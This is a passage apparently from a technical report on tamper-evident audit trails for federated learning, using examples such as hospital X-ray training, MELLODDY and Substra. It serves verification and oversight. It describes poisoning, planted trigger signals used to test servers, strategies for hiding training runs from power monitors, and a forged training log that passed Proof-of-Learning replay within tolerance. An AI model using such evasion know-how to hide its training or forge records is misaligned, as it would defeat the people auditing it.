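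*Blockchain-based Monitoring for Poison Attack Detection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Al Mallah and López, 2022) applies the same idea across rounds. Each worker keeps its updates on its own machine, adds their hashes to a Merkle tree and sends the signed root to a group of monitoring nodes, which store it on the ledger. The monitors then choose a random stretch of rounds, and the worker must hand over its updates from those rounds with their Merkle paths. As with the regulator's sample of X-rays, the worker has to commit to its updates before it knows which ones will be checked.

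Al Mallah and López preferred the tree to a list of separate hashes or one hash of all the updates, for the same reasons that favour using a tree for hospital D's X-rays. For 12 rounds, though, the tree saves very little, and separate records also establish when each update existed. A growing tree does that only if the monitors also check that each new root extends the earlier ones, as the witnesses of a transparency log do.

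The test of this design was small, with ten workers, four ledger nodes and 246 records of trips by car or train. When one worker began sending random updates, training converged only with the monitoring. The commitments guarantee only that the monitors see the worker's original updates, and a separate method has to detect the bad ones.

### Missing files and omitted updates

In the Al Mallah and López design, each worker holds the only copy of the evidence about itself, so a worker can hide that evidence by claiming that a disk failed. The consortium must either treat a missing file as a failed check or keep copies on machines that the worker doesn't control.

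Careless storage can do the same damage. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) claims full auditability because the hash of every update stays on the ledger, but its software deletes the files of old rounds to save disk space. After that, an auditor can see who submitted a hash and when, but can't replay the round. Marchioro and colleagues also discuss link rot, in which web addresses stop working. They give each file a persistent identifier that stays valid when the file moves, but somebody still has to keep the file, as with IPFS. The hospitals can easily avoid these problems if each keeps all 6.1 gigabytes, encrypted if necessary.

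If only C's round 7 update is lost, the regulator can reconstruct it approximately. The average change to the parameter was 1, so the four changes added up to 4. A, B and D contributed 10, which leaves −6 for C. Because of rounding, the reconstructed file wouldn't match the hash in record 38. The method also assumes that the aggregator averaged honestly.

A few missing files may do little harm during training. Balla and Lalis simulated 50 clients and made up to half of the updates unavailable. Every round still finished, and the final accuracy changed by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. The hospitals have less margin for missing files, since losing one removes a quarter of the images from a round.

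The aggregator can also leave out an update on purpose, which breaks the fourth premise, that the record is complete. If record 40 lists only A, B and D, anyone can see that C is missing. If it lists all four but the aggregator averaged only three, a replay will produce a different result. A false excuse is harder to detect. The aggregator can say that C's file was unavailable at the deadline, and a later replay can't check this because the file may have become available since. AuditFL's coordinator tries a limited number of times to fetch a file and then skips it, and the client loses its deposit. Balla and Lalis acknowledge that a coordinator might abuse this. The coordinator also scores each update on validation images and merges only those with a positive score. An auditor can't check the scores unless the images are public.

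Before the deadline, each hospital could download the others' files, check the hashes and sign one entry listing the files it received. If three hospitals had signed for C's file, the aggregator could hardly claim that it was missing. These receipts would add 48 records over the run. They also work with encrypted files if the ledger holds the hash of the encrypted version, as in iGRAIL.

### Secure aggregation hides what the auditor needs

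All of this assumes that the aggregator can read the updates. Many federated systems prevent that with secure aggregation, because updates can reveal things about patients. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts:

| Hospital | True change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +17 +5 +30 | 56 |
| B | +2 | −17 +8 +21 | 14 |
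| C | −6 | −5 −8 +12 | −7 |
| D | +4 | −30 −21 −12 | −59 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The masks cancel, so the aggregator learns only the total. Real systems use much larger numbers so that the masked values look random. The regulator can't see the separate updates either. The ledger would hold a hash of C's masked update, and if she opened that file she would find −7, from which she could learn nothing about the bug. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) warn in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* that the server can also omit or alter updates without anyone noticing.

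One compromise lets the aggregator see the updates and hides them from everybody else. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, have each client publish commitments of a special kind, called Pedersen commitments. To commit to a value m, the client picks a random number o and publishes

c = m·G + o·H

where G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, usually points on an elliptic curve. Unlike SHA-256 hashes, these commitments can be added. The sum of the four hospitals' commitments is a commitment to the sum of their values, here 4. An aggregator that dropped C's update would have a total of 10, and couldn't make it fit.

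Their aggregator also excludes updates that point in an unusual direction compared with the others. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers verify that it filtered and averaged by the rules without seeing the underlying data. In their tests against several attacks, the average loss of accuracy stayed below 4%, and making and checking the proofs took minutes.

This design has drawbacks for an audit trail. The proofs are designed to hide which updates the aggregator excluded, and even how many, so that attackers can't learn to stay just inside the limit. A patient-safety office therefore couldn't use them to find out whether C's update went into the model. The design also needs a commitment of about 32 bytes for each parameter. For the X-ray model, that comes to 800 megabytes per update, eight times the size of the update itself. And if the doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves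 prove justified, a cheat could open a commitment on such a curve to any value.

Other designs keep the masks and provide a way to check the total. In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino (2025) attach a tag to each update. The tags can be combined in the same way as the updates, so clients can check the total without seeing each other's contributions. The design in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) is meant to let any auditor do the same, with proofs of 10 to 100 kilobytes for routine rounds.

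These designs must also handle participants who drop out. If D goes offline after the others have sent their masked updates, its masks no longer cancel, and the other hospitals must reveal shares of a secret so that the server can remove the masks. A dishonest server could tell some hospitals that D had dropped out and others that it had not, then use their answers to unmask D's update. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), clients sign messages that confirm who took part, and they stop if the server's account is inconsistent. The hospitals could record those messages on the ledger as good evidence of who was in each round.

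Qin and colleagues use a planted signal instead of heavy cryptography to check whether the server includes clients' updates. In each round, one client, whose identity the server doesn't know, trains its update to react to a secret pattern. Hospital B might stamp a tiny square on some X-rays and teach the model to call them "fracture". If the new shared model reacts to the square, the server included B's update. The reaction fades in later rounds, and each participant finishes with some training on clean data. The method ran more than 1,000 times faster than cryptographic alternatives on a common image model, and Qin and colleagues report a 99.99% chance of detection if a server omits updates for 100 rounds. It is much weaker against a single omission. If the server dropped only C's update in round 7, there would be a one in four chance that C was the tester. The regulator would also have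 to rely on C's own report of the result, and a medical regulator may object to planted faults, even temporary ones.

In *OPFL* (2026), clients commit to evidence of their local training before they learn which parts a committee will check. The committee members then check those parts through a joint calculation that keeps the evidence hidden from each of them, as long as not too many collude. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the aggregation runs inside trusted hardware, and clients audit and sign a chain of evidence about it. That protection can fail if a dishonest server fills the group of auditors with accomplices.

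Masks hide less in a small group, because any three of the four hospitals can find the fourth's update by subtracting their own from the total, the same arithmetic that recovered C's lost file. The hospitals may therefore do better with a simpler arrangement. They use masks during training, but each also keeps its unmasked update, records the update's hash on the ledger and signs a contract to open the file to the regulator after an incident. The regulator can then replay round 7. If one hospital recorded a false file, the average won't match the shared model, though she won't know which hospital lied. C has the least reason to keep its file safe, but if the file is lost, she could work out roughly what was in it from the other three.

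## A consortium ledger in use: the MELLODDY drug-discovery network

Ten competing drug companies have trained models together much as the four hospitals do, but on a far larger scale. Their project, MELLODDY (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery), ran from 2019 to 2022 under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a joint programme of the European Union and the drug industry. *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020), published by the French AI company Owkin, lists the companies as Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Servier, Janssen, Merck KGaA and Novartis. Owkin supplied the platform, based on its open-source software Substra, which its developers had built on Hyperledger Fabric. MELLODDY is probably the best-documented project to train models on software of this kind.

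### Ten sets of trade secrets

Drug chemists run assays, laboratory tests that measure properties such as how strongly a molecule blocks a protein. A model trained on past results can predict how an untested molecule will behave. Each company in MELLODDY had decades of results and treated them as trade secrets, because patents did not yet cover most of them.

Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, report that the companies contributed about 100 million main measurements, from over 40,000 assays on some 20 million compounds. The companies also contributed about 2 billion auxiliary measurements, mostly from quicker tests at a single concentration. *MELLODDY* (2022), the companion scientific paper, gives a total of more than 2.6 billion. The main measurements still covered only about one in 8,000 of the possible compound-assay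 pairs.

Each company prepared its data on its own premises, using shared software that turned every molecule into a row of numbers describing its structure. The companies removed the original structures and the assay names, so each assay appeared on the platform only as a column number, and its owner kept the list of what the columns meant. An auditor could have checked that a company trained on the column it had registered, but would have needed that private list to learn what the column measured.

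All ten companies jointly trained the lower part of the model, called the trunk. Each kept its own upper part, the head, which turned the trunk's output into predictions for that company's assays. At every step, each company computed its changes to the trunk, masked them through secure aggregation and sent them to a central server, which combined them.

### What Substra's ledger held

Galtier and Marini (2019), in *Substra*, describe the original design. Every organisation runs a node with its own copy of a Fabric ledger, and keeps its data and models in ordinary storage. The ledger holds hashes, addresses and permissions:

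| Object | Main entries in the ledger |
|---|---|
| Data sample | Hash, the datasets it belongs to, whether it is reserved for testing |
| Dataset | Owner, hash of the script that opens the files, permissions |
| Algorithm | Owner, hash of the code, permissions |
| Training task | Algorithm, input models, output model, data used and where it is stored, status, creator, permissions |
| Evaluation task | Model, test data, scoring method, status, creator |

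A training task's status is "waiting", "todo", "doing", "done" or "failed". Substra's ledger therefore contains the plan for a run as well as its history. Suppose company A lets company B train an algorithm on A's data:

1. A registers the hashes of its data and gives B permission to process the data but not to download them.
2. B registers its algorithm.
3. B requests a training task. The ledger's chaincode checks the permissions on the data, the algorithm and any starting model. If B lacks one of them, the task never enters the ledger.
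4. A's node finds the new task in the ledger, downloads the algorithm and runs it on A's data.
5. A's node writes the result to the ledger, including the hash of the new model and its score.
6. B receives the model only if the permissions allow it.

By default, a new model has only the permissions shared by everything used to train it. If company A's data are open to companies A, B and C, and the algorithm is open to B, C and D, only B and C may use the model.

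This order of events suits an audit trail because a Substra node starts a task only once the task is in the ledger, whereas a developer who writes the record after training can leave out an embarrassing run. But the rule binds only the software, so the company that owns the machine could copy its own data to another computer and train there without leaving any record. Galtier and Marini concede a similar limit when they discuss stolen models, since no program running on somebody else's machine can be fully secure. The ledger also identifies only organisations, so it would show that Bayer had launched a task but not which employee had.

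MELLODDY may not have run on a distributed ledger throughout. Owkin's *Federated learning in healthcare* (2021) describes the project as based on distributed ledger technology and Substra as built on Fabric. Oldenhof and colleagues write that the orchestrator, which hands out tasks, could be central or distributed over a ledger, but they don't specify which mode the production runs used. The companies probably used the Fabric mode for at least part of the project.

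### The third-year run

The companies did one large run each year. The third consisted of 219 compute plans and cost about 1.2 million dollars in computing. A compute plan is Substra's term for a linked set of training, aggregation and evaluation tasks. A typical plan needed around 20 passes through the data, with 50 or 80 minibatches in each. The companies registered each minibatch as a separate data sample, so the record could show which data went into which step. The hospitals' ledger can't show this because it has one dataset manifest per hospital.

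This level of detail produces many records. If each minibatch was one round, with ten training tasks and one aggregation, a plan with 50 minibatches needed about 11,000 tasks. The 219 plans would then need about 2.4 million, compared with 65 records for the hospitals' whole run. Writing the records was unlikely to slow training much, because one minibatch took two to ten minutes and Fabric usually writes a record within a couple of seconds. Oldenhof and colleagues name memory and communication between the companies as the main bottlenecks.

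All ten companies got better models than they could train alone. Oldenhof and colleagues report typical gains of 4% at sorting active from inactive molecules, 2% at estimating the strength of an effect, and 10% in the range of molecules for which the model was confident. These percentages are shares of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so a company whose own model scored 0.70 out of 1 at sorting molecules would reach about 0.712 with a 4% gain. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a later review, gives starting scores of 0.6 to 0.8 on this measure and calls the improvements modest. The gains were markedly larger for assays of safety and of how the body handles a drug, according to the companion paper, and they levelled off as the companies added data.

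This gain is not evidence for the ledger, because a trusted server that combined the same updates would have produced the same models. The final models also have no test scores, because in the last phase the companies retrained on all their data, using the best settings from earlier phases, and had no unseen data left for testing. Oldenhof and colleagues plausibly assume that these models are better than the tested ones because they learned from more data. But even a perfect record of the final phase would only link each model to the test score of a related model trained on 80% of the data.

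### The audit and the curious rivals

Cirosec, an outside security firm, audited the platform before the companies put their data on it. Each company's own experts reviewed the findings and the code, and all the partners signed off. At least three companies then had to review every later code change before it went live. This rule resembles a Fabric endorsement policy applied to code changes. It may have done more for trust than the ledger did, since a hidden change could have leaked a company's data.

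The audit was about keeping data secret. CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY*, the EU's summary of the project, states that the platform met technical and data security standards that the partners had set together. The project also tested its privacy protections against various attacks. Neither CORDIS nor Oldenhof and colleagues describe anyone trying to alter the ledger, or an auditor trying to reconstruct a model from it.

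Privacy was a serious concern. In a membership inference attack, a rival tries to work out whether a company's training data included a particular compound, which could reveal what the company is working on. Oldenhof and colleagues report that such an attack was more than 90% accurate when the attacker had a single company's update.

That figure is easy to misread. Suppose a rival tests 1,000 compounds, of which the company has used 10, and the attack is right 90% of the time for used and unused compounds alike. It would correctly flag 9 compounds and wrongly flag 99, so only one flag in 12 would be right. A rival that already suspected a few particular compounds would learn far more from each result.

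Secure aggregation was the main defence. The companies also added a second mask that only they could remove, so the server never saw even the combined update. A company could still attack the combined update and learn that some company had used a compound, but not which one. If one company dropped out, the others could compare the updates before and after and attribute the difference to it. The design therefore required all ten companies to stay connected, and the project recommended contracts that allowed companies to join or leave only in groups.

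This makes an audit harder. Each hospital could keep an unmasked update for the regulator to open after an accident. A drug company would probably refuse to give such a file to anyone who might leak it, because it is what an attacker needs for the 90% attack.

The risk analysis assumed that participants were "honest but curious", meaning they would follow the rules while trying to learn each other's secrets. Oldenhof and colleagues said they left out active attacks because auditors had checked the code and because a company that poisoned the shared model would lose more accuracy than its rivals. A company that wanted a good model itself therefore had no incentive to poison it.

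The second reason holds for a drug company acting in its own interest. It doesn't cover a thief with a company's credentials, who has no use for the model, or an honest mistake such as a wrong unit conversion. The shared software checked whether activity values were plausible, which would catch some mistakes.

MELLODDY's risk analysis also gives little reason to prefer Fabric to a database, because it assumes that everyone follows the rules. Galtier and Marini argue for a shared ledger because members shouldn't have to trust a central party to keep the record honestly. If everyone follows the rules, an ordinary database run by one member is enough.

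The companies' ten nodes were also not fully independent. Each company had its own Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, but all the accounts belonged to one AWS organisation. Kubermatic, one of the technical partners, ran a central account that included the system for issuing digital certificates. If that system also issued the ledger's identities, an attacker who broke into it might have been able to impersonate several companies at once.

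### Substra without Fabric

Substra's developers later removed the Fabric mode. Version 0.34.0 was the last to use *hlf-k8s*, the repository for the Fabric component, which has been read-only since 5 February 2024. Development of the rest of Substra continued, and its *Changelog* lists releases up to 0.39.0 in September 2024.

A central PostgreSQL database now holds the orchestrator's records. According to Substra's documentation, users must therefore trust whoever operates the database "not to tamper with it". The hashes still reveal a changed file unless someone has also changed the hash in the database. The design no longer prevents the operator from deleting a failed task or showing two companies different histories.

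The developers give no reason for the change in the repository's notice, the documentation or the changelog. One possible reason is the work of running Fabric. In Substra's *What's up, doc?*, a member of the project complains that Substra needs many separate components, each in a specific version. Fabric was one of those components, but the post was written long before any decision to drop it and doesn't blame Fabric in particular. Customers may also never have asked for the distributed mode, or may have been happy for Owkin or another partner to run the database.

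Substra could recover much of the lost protection without Fabric if the operator kept the records in a transparency log and the companies acted as its witnesses.

### How much demand there was for a ledger

The strongest evidence of demand for a ledger is that ten competing drug companies joined a project with "ledger" in its name. In 2021 Owkin argued that competitors needed a shared ledger because it required them to trust the technology rather than one another. LF AI & Data (2021), the foundation that hosts Substra, advertised "secure and trustless traceability of all operations". These claims come from the supplier and the foundation hosting Substra, and they show what Owkin thought would persuade drug companies.

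The companies' own aims are less clear. CORDIS lists five objectives for the project: a secure platform, an audit and stress test, enough privacy for sensitive data, better predictions, and a wider range of molecules. They do not include a tamper-evident record. Drug companies have kept using federated learning since MELLODDY. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which lets other companies use Lilly's models in return for training on their data, and FAITE, a pilot among five companies. Aliza Apple, who runs TuneLab, says improving the models is "the entire premise of the project".

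Hospitals may need a ledger even less than drug companies do. Owkin noted in 2021 that hospitals compete less and generally regard each other as trusted partners. It argued for a ledger in hospitals mostly to support compliance and repeatable research, and a transparency log could support both.

MELLODDY shows that ten competitors can agree on common formats, permissions and code reviews, and train together for three years. It didn't test whether a consortium ledger withstands a dishonest member. The project's published accounts describe no attack on the ledger, and no dispute in which one company used its records against another. It is hard to tell from outside whether there was no attack or one went unnoticed.

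### FICO's ledger inside one company

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses a blockchain for a different purpose, to record the decisions its data scientists make while they build a model. Zoldi, its chief analytics officer, describes this ledger in *Going Beyond Bitcoin* (2019). He had seen banks lose track of a model when the scientist who built it left and somebody deleted the files. From 2010, before each project, his teams signed a document that set out the goals, data, tests and who would do what. In 2018 he applied for a patent on putting these steps on a blockchain.

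FICO's ledger records who wrote each variable (a model input), who tested it and which manager approved it. If a regulator objects to variable 51817, FICO can search the ledger for every model that uses it. Substra's ledger could identify the exact files behind a model but not the people. The patient-safety office in the earlier example wanted to know who had approved the wider rollout, so FICO's kind of record would be more useful to it.

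However, FICO's ledger protects against tampering less well than a consortium's. One company writes all the entries, and Zoldi doesn't mention copies held outside it, so a regulator would have to trust FICO not to rewrite the chain. He also writes that the process gives a high level of confidence that nobody has added a variable that introduces bias, but the ledger can show only that a reviewer approved the variable, and the reviewer may have missed the bias. Most of the benefit Zoldi describes seems to come from having people agree on the work beforehand and sign for it, which his teams were already doing on ordinary documents eight years before the patent application.

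## The oracle problem: a protected record can be false or incomplete

The unnoticed bias that could enter FICO's ledger is an example of the oracle problem. A ledger can protect an entry, but nobody can tell from the ledger alone whether the entry describes the outside world accurately. This problem is the main threat to the fourth premise, that the record is complete and true.

### Why blockchains need oracles

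The name "oracle" comes from smart contracts, programs such as Fabric's chaincode that a blockchain's nodes run and that can pay out money automatically. Hearn's 2011 Bitcoin wiki page *Contract* describes an old man who wants his grandson to inherit some bitcoin when he dies. The nodes can check signatures and dates, but they can't observe a death. Hearn's solution was an oracle, a server with its own key that signs the payment when its sources report that the man has died. The family has to trust whoever runs the server, who could be mistaken, hacked or bribed.

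The nodes can't look up the answer themselves, because they must all get the same result from the same transaction. Collins's *Oracles* page in the Ethereum documentation gives the example of an exchange rate. The rate changes constantly, so one node might compute 3 and another 7, and they would never agree on the next block. Somebody therefore looks up the value once and writes it to the ledger for every node to use. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) describes this as a privilege, because the oracle inserts data that the other nodes have not agreed on.

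Attackers have exploited that privilege. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that 41 attacks of this type cost automated lending and trading services over $400 million in 2022. Researchers had often ignored the risk. Only 15% of 142 journal papers on blockchain applications considered oracles.

Caldarelli (2025) argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that the problem persists because it concerns knowledge more than technology. Better software can protect a statement, but it can't supply a missing observation. This weakness also affects paper logbooks and, as Yaga and colleagues note, all digital systems, because a sensor can malfunction and a person can type something false.

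### Payments and training records

The oracle problem mostly does not affect payments, because a balance is the sum of earlier ledger entries and no fact outside the ledger could contradict it. If hospital A has 5 coins, pays 3 to B and then tries to pay 4 to C, every node can see that A has only 2 left.

The party that does the training work usually also writes the entry for it. Hospital D's update for round 7 (record 39) is a claim that D took the shared model in record 35, trained it on the X-rays in its signed manifest, and got a file with a certain hash. The other hospitals can check D's signature and confirm that record 35 was the current model, but they did not observe the training, which took place on D's server.

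Some training records do resemble payments. An entry that approves a model for the wards is true because the right person signed it, and anyone with the files can check an average by recomputing it. The oracle problem therefore mainly affects 52 of the hospitals' 65 records, the four dataset manifests and the 48 updates, which link the model to the patients.

Adding nodes doesn't help detect a false input, because every endorsing peer runs the same check on the same input. That check covers only the request's form, signature and permissions and the values already in the ledger. Additional peers would catch only a peer that misreported the result of the check. More endorsements could also mislead a reader, who might take three hospitals' signatures as support for D's claim when they show only that the entry was admissible.

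Chaincode can reject implausible entries. For example, if local training takes at least five hours, it could reject an update that arrives ten minutes after the shared model was sent out. A dishonest participant could still pass this check by waiting long enough before submitting.

### Four ways hospital D's record can mislead

| Failure | What the ledger holds | What happened at hospital D |
|---|---|---|
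| False description | A manifest stating that two radiologists labelled every image | A program copied the labels from old reports |
| Mismatch | The Merkle root of dataset version 3 | The training script read version 2 from an old folder |
| Missing entry | One update for round 7 | D trained 20 updates and submitted the one with the best score |
| Faulty source | Correct hashes of the images and labels in D's archive | For a week, one scanner filed 900 X-rays under the wrong patients |

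Each of these records would pass every check described so far. The regulator could sample 300 images against D's root, and all 300 would match. The false description passes because the root fixes the labels but not how D got them. The mismatch passes because D still has version 3 and can produce any image the regulator asks for. The mismatch is probably the easiest failure to cause by accident, since it takes only one out-of-date path in a settings file.

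The 19 unrecorded updates matter because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Suppose all 20 updates are equally good and their test scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The best will on average score about 2.8 points above the true figure, and the ledger will hold only that one. D could also add 60,000 images from a private clinic without its permission, and the hash of the resulting update would still be genuine.

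In the faulty scanner example, nobody lies. D's entry accurately describes the files but not the patients. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models* treats this as a separate case, in which the oracle is trustworthy and works properly but the data was wrong at the source. Better supervision of D's staff would not reveal the error, because they believe the entry too.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a June 2026 internet standard on transparency logs by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, states that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. Issuers can make false statements, by mistake or on purpose, and can register some statements and withhold others.

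### Several witnesses

Hearn's remedy was to require signatures from several oracles, which he warned must be independent and not in collusion. The oracles must also be able to observe the same event, as thousands of people can with an exchange rate, but only people at D see D's training.

The other hospitals' updates are not a substitute, because A, B and C trained on different patients. If D's update looks unusual, D may have used the wrong data, or it may treat older people. Caldarelli makes the same point about price oracles that discard extreme values, since they can reject a correct price and report an incorrect average.

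Voting doesn't solve the problem either if the voters didn't witness what they are voting on. Some oracle networks make reporters put up money and penalise those who disagree with the majority. Collins notes that this can't prevent "lazy validation", in which reporters follow the majority without checking anything. Hospitals asked to vote on D's dataset would have little choice but to do the same.

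D can create real witnesses by involving outsiders in the work. The company that runs D's image archive could sign a count of the files it exported, and a cloud provider could sign a list of the jobs it ran. *A Penalty-Aware, Blockchain-based Cloud Monitoring System* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which several organisations run the same contract to confirm that stored data came from a trusted third party. This confirms only the data's source, so the value of the check depends on what the third party saw.

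### Scanners that sign their images

A scanner could sign each X-ray as it takes it, using a key that never leaves the machine. D could not then invent or alter images unnoticed, and an image from elsewhere would lack the right signature. If each scanner also numbered its images, a gap in the numbers would show that D had left some out.

This works if the scanner measures correctly, the key stays inside it, and the disputed fact is something the scanner captured, which excludes a diagnosis because a doctor adds it later. The faulty scanner in the table would sign its 900 misfiled images like any others. Caldarelli describes the same gap in Oraclize, an early oracle service whose cryptographic proofs showed that nobody had altered data in delivery but not that the data was true. Removing a patient's name from an image file also changes the file and breaks its signature, unless the scanner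 signs the pixels separately.

### Deposits

Public blockchains often make participants lock up money that they lose if they cheat. This deters D only if somebody can prove the fraud and the deposit is large enough. Suppose D would gain 100,000 euros by using the clinic's images, with a one in ten chance of getting caught and losing both the gain and the deposit. Before counting the deposit, D's expected gain is 90,000 euros, so the deposit would have to exceed 900,000 euros.

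AuditFL keeps a client's deposit only for faults that the coordinator can establish from the files, such as a missing update or one with the wrong shape. Under Balla and Lalis's rules, a client that submits a well-formed update trained on the wrong images gets its deposit back. Their threat model includes clients that misreport their own figures, but the ledger enforces only the payment arithmetic. Deposits therefore work much better against missing files than against false statements about data.

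### Liability for false entries

A consortium of identified members can use the law instead. Yaga and colleagues mention contracts with clauses on misconduct. *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024), a review of blockchains in accounting, similarly favors a private ledger on which each signature belongs to a real-world authority that takes responsibility for the truth of the data.

A ledger makes such a claim easier to bring because D can't easily deny what it signed or when. Birkholz and colleagues likewise say that transparency holds dishonest issuers accountable but does not prevent dishonesty. The standard does not cover liability.

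Courts still have to decide whether a blockchain entry is true. A Vermont law, reproduced in Vermont Statutes Online's *Blockchain enabling*, lets a court presume that a blockchain record is authentic, that its date is right, and that the person it identifies made it. The presumption explicitly excludes the truth of the contents. The law also treats a record as self-authenticating if a qualified person swears to it, but that oath covers how the record was kept, so the hospitals would need a separate declaration about the training.

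Liability works when an entry is specific enough to be false, a named party vouches for it, and someone eventually discovers the truth. The wording of the records therefore matters a lot. If D signs only a hash, it makes no claim about the other 19 updates or the clinic's images. If D also signs "we trained this update only on images under this root, and we trained no others in this round", the omission becomes a false statement that the consortium can penalise. This adds one sentence to each record and is probably the easiest improvement available to the hospitals.

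Heavy penalties can also discourage people from admitting honest mistakes. The standard allows an issuer to register a corrected statement that replaces the earlier one, while the original stays in the log. A consortium could exempt corrections from penalties if they are made before anyone complains, so that a technician who finds the wrong folder in the settings file has a reason to report it.

### Outside audits

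An auditor can visit hospital D and compare the record with sources that D did not write for the ledger, such as the archive's export log, the scanners' service reports and the job list on the training server. The audit works if the auditor is independent, has access to those sources, and chooses what to check after D has signed. In the strongest test, the auditor would also repeat some of the training and compare the result with the recorded update.

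If outside radiologists compared 300 randomly chosen X-rays with the patients' medical notes, they would have only a 23% chance of picking any of the 900 misfiled images, which make up less than 0.1% of the archive. An auditor who took a few images from every scanner and every week would be much more likely to find one.

### Evidence of an unrecorded run

An auditor can check an existing entry, but has nothing to check when one is missing. The simplest defence is to refuse anything without a record. Kainan and Hershman propose this for software written by AI agents, where a change with missing evidence does not go into production. Under the same rule, the wards would never run an unrecorded model. The rule would not expose D's 19 discarded updates, or the clinic's images behind a properly recorded update.

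Computing time can also be checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows what its chips were doing for a large enough share of the time to rule out a big undeclared run. Suppose D's server has eight graphics processors and the project lasts 30 days, which makes 5,760 chip-hours. D's 12 recorded rounds took 40 chip-hours each, or 480 in total, and the job list explains another 4,900. That leaves 380 unexplained, so D can't have repeated the whole project in secret, but it could have trained nine extra updates. Accounting for 93% of the time is not enough here because D's training is such a small part of the server's work. The check also depends on the job list being honest, and D keeps that list itself.

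A power meter doesn't depend on D's honesty. Training on many chips alternates between heavy calculation and lighter communication about once a second, so its power draw rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's supply. It detected at least 96% of training runs that operators didn't try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best hiding strategy escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of runs. In small-scale tests, that strategy also required 93 to 267% more computation to train equally well.

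These results come from simulated data in which the main run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. A small job among a hospital's other computing would probably be much harder to spot. The meter also can't identify which images were used, so it might show that D trained on a day with no recorded round, but not that D used the clinic's X-rays in round 7.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looks for secret sites by their electricity use. Even a cluster of 16 high-end chips uses about 20 times as much power on average as a household, too much to hide behind a home meter. Its constant load also stands out among businesses if the operator does nothing to disguise it. A hospital already draws a lot of power day and night, so the method would probably not help the regulator with D.

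Large training runs also leave financial records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B under one proposed set of limits would cost about 441 million dollars, and recommends auditing organisations suspected of hiding such purchases. It also favours inspections, which have a precedent in the 2011 treaty that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year.

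Nineteen extra updates on an X-ray model would add almost nothing to D's bills. The most likely evidence of them is the archive's export log, or the account of an engineer who remembers running them and is willing to talk.

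## Ways to tie a record to the computation

Three technical methods could give an auditor better evidence than an export log or an engineer's memory. Each would test whether hospital D's update for round 7 (record 39) came from the X-rays in its manifest. The auditor can repeat part of D's training and compare the results. D can train inside trusted hardware that signs a report of the code it ran. Or D can supply a mathematical proof that its update follows from the inputs it committed to.

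### Repeating chosen steps

Repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the original. Berghoff therefore suggested that the developer hash checkpoints along the way and let the verifier choose which stretches of the run to recompute. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed a similar idea into a full protocol. They intended it for settling who trained a disputed model and for checking the work of hired computers that share a training job.

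The developer's log contains the weights at regular intervals, the numbers of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it, and can post the signature on a public ledger so that nobody else can claim the log first. The verifier then works through five steps:

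1. Starting point. She uses a statistical test to check that the first weights look random in the way the developer claims. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. Selection. For each pass through the data, she measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and picks the few largest moves.
3. Data. She asks for the examples used in those stretches and checks them against the hashes.
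4. Replay. She loads the checkpoint at the start of each stretch, repeats the training steps and compares her result with the checkpoint at the end.
5. Verdict. She accepts the log if every difference is within a set tolerance.

The largest updates are the most suspicious because genuine updates tend to be small, and a developer who faked part of the log would probably leave a large jump.

Suppose hospital D trains in batches of 256 images and saves a checkpoint every 64 steps, which divides each pass through its data into 64 stretches. If the regulator repeats three stretches from one pass, she does about 5% of that pass's computation. But she also needs the 49,152 X-rays that D used in those stretches, about half a terabyte of patient data. D would probably insist that she work on a machine inside the hospital, and she would have to trust that machine.

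### Why two honest runs differ

Rounding differences in graphics processors make identical training runs diverge. Jia and colleagues measured this divergence in two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 passes through 50,000 small images. They scaled the distance between models so that 1 is the distance between two models trained from scratch by separate parties.

With ResNet-20, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, but repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps gave about 0.96, which means the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings that force a fixed order of operations cut the full-run error to 0.57, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not help with ResNet-50.

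Differences between the original run and the repeat build up with every step, so the verifier can repeat only short stretches, each starting from a logged checkpoint. Saving one checkpoint per pass, as many developers already do, kept the error well below 1.

The tolerance leaves room for cheating. The verifier in *SciCheck* measures the error in each stretch as a share of the distance the weights moved. For one type of image model, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own test run. One forged run passed even though the verifier happened to repeat the stretch in which the forger had stopped training after 35 of the 50 steps, because the error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

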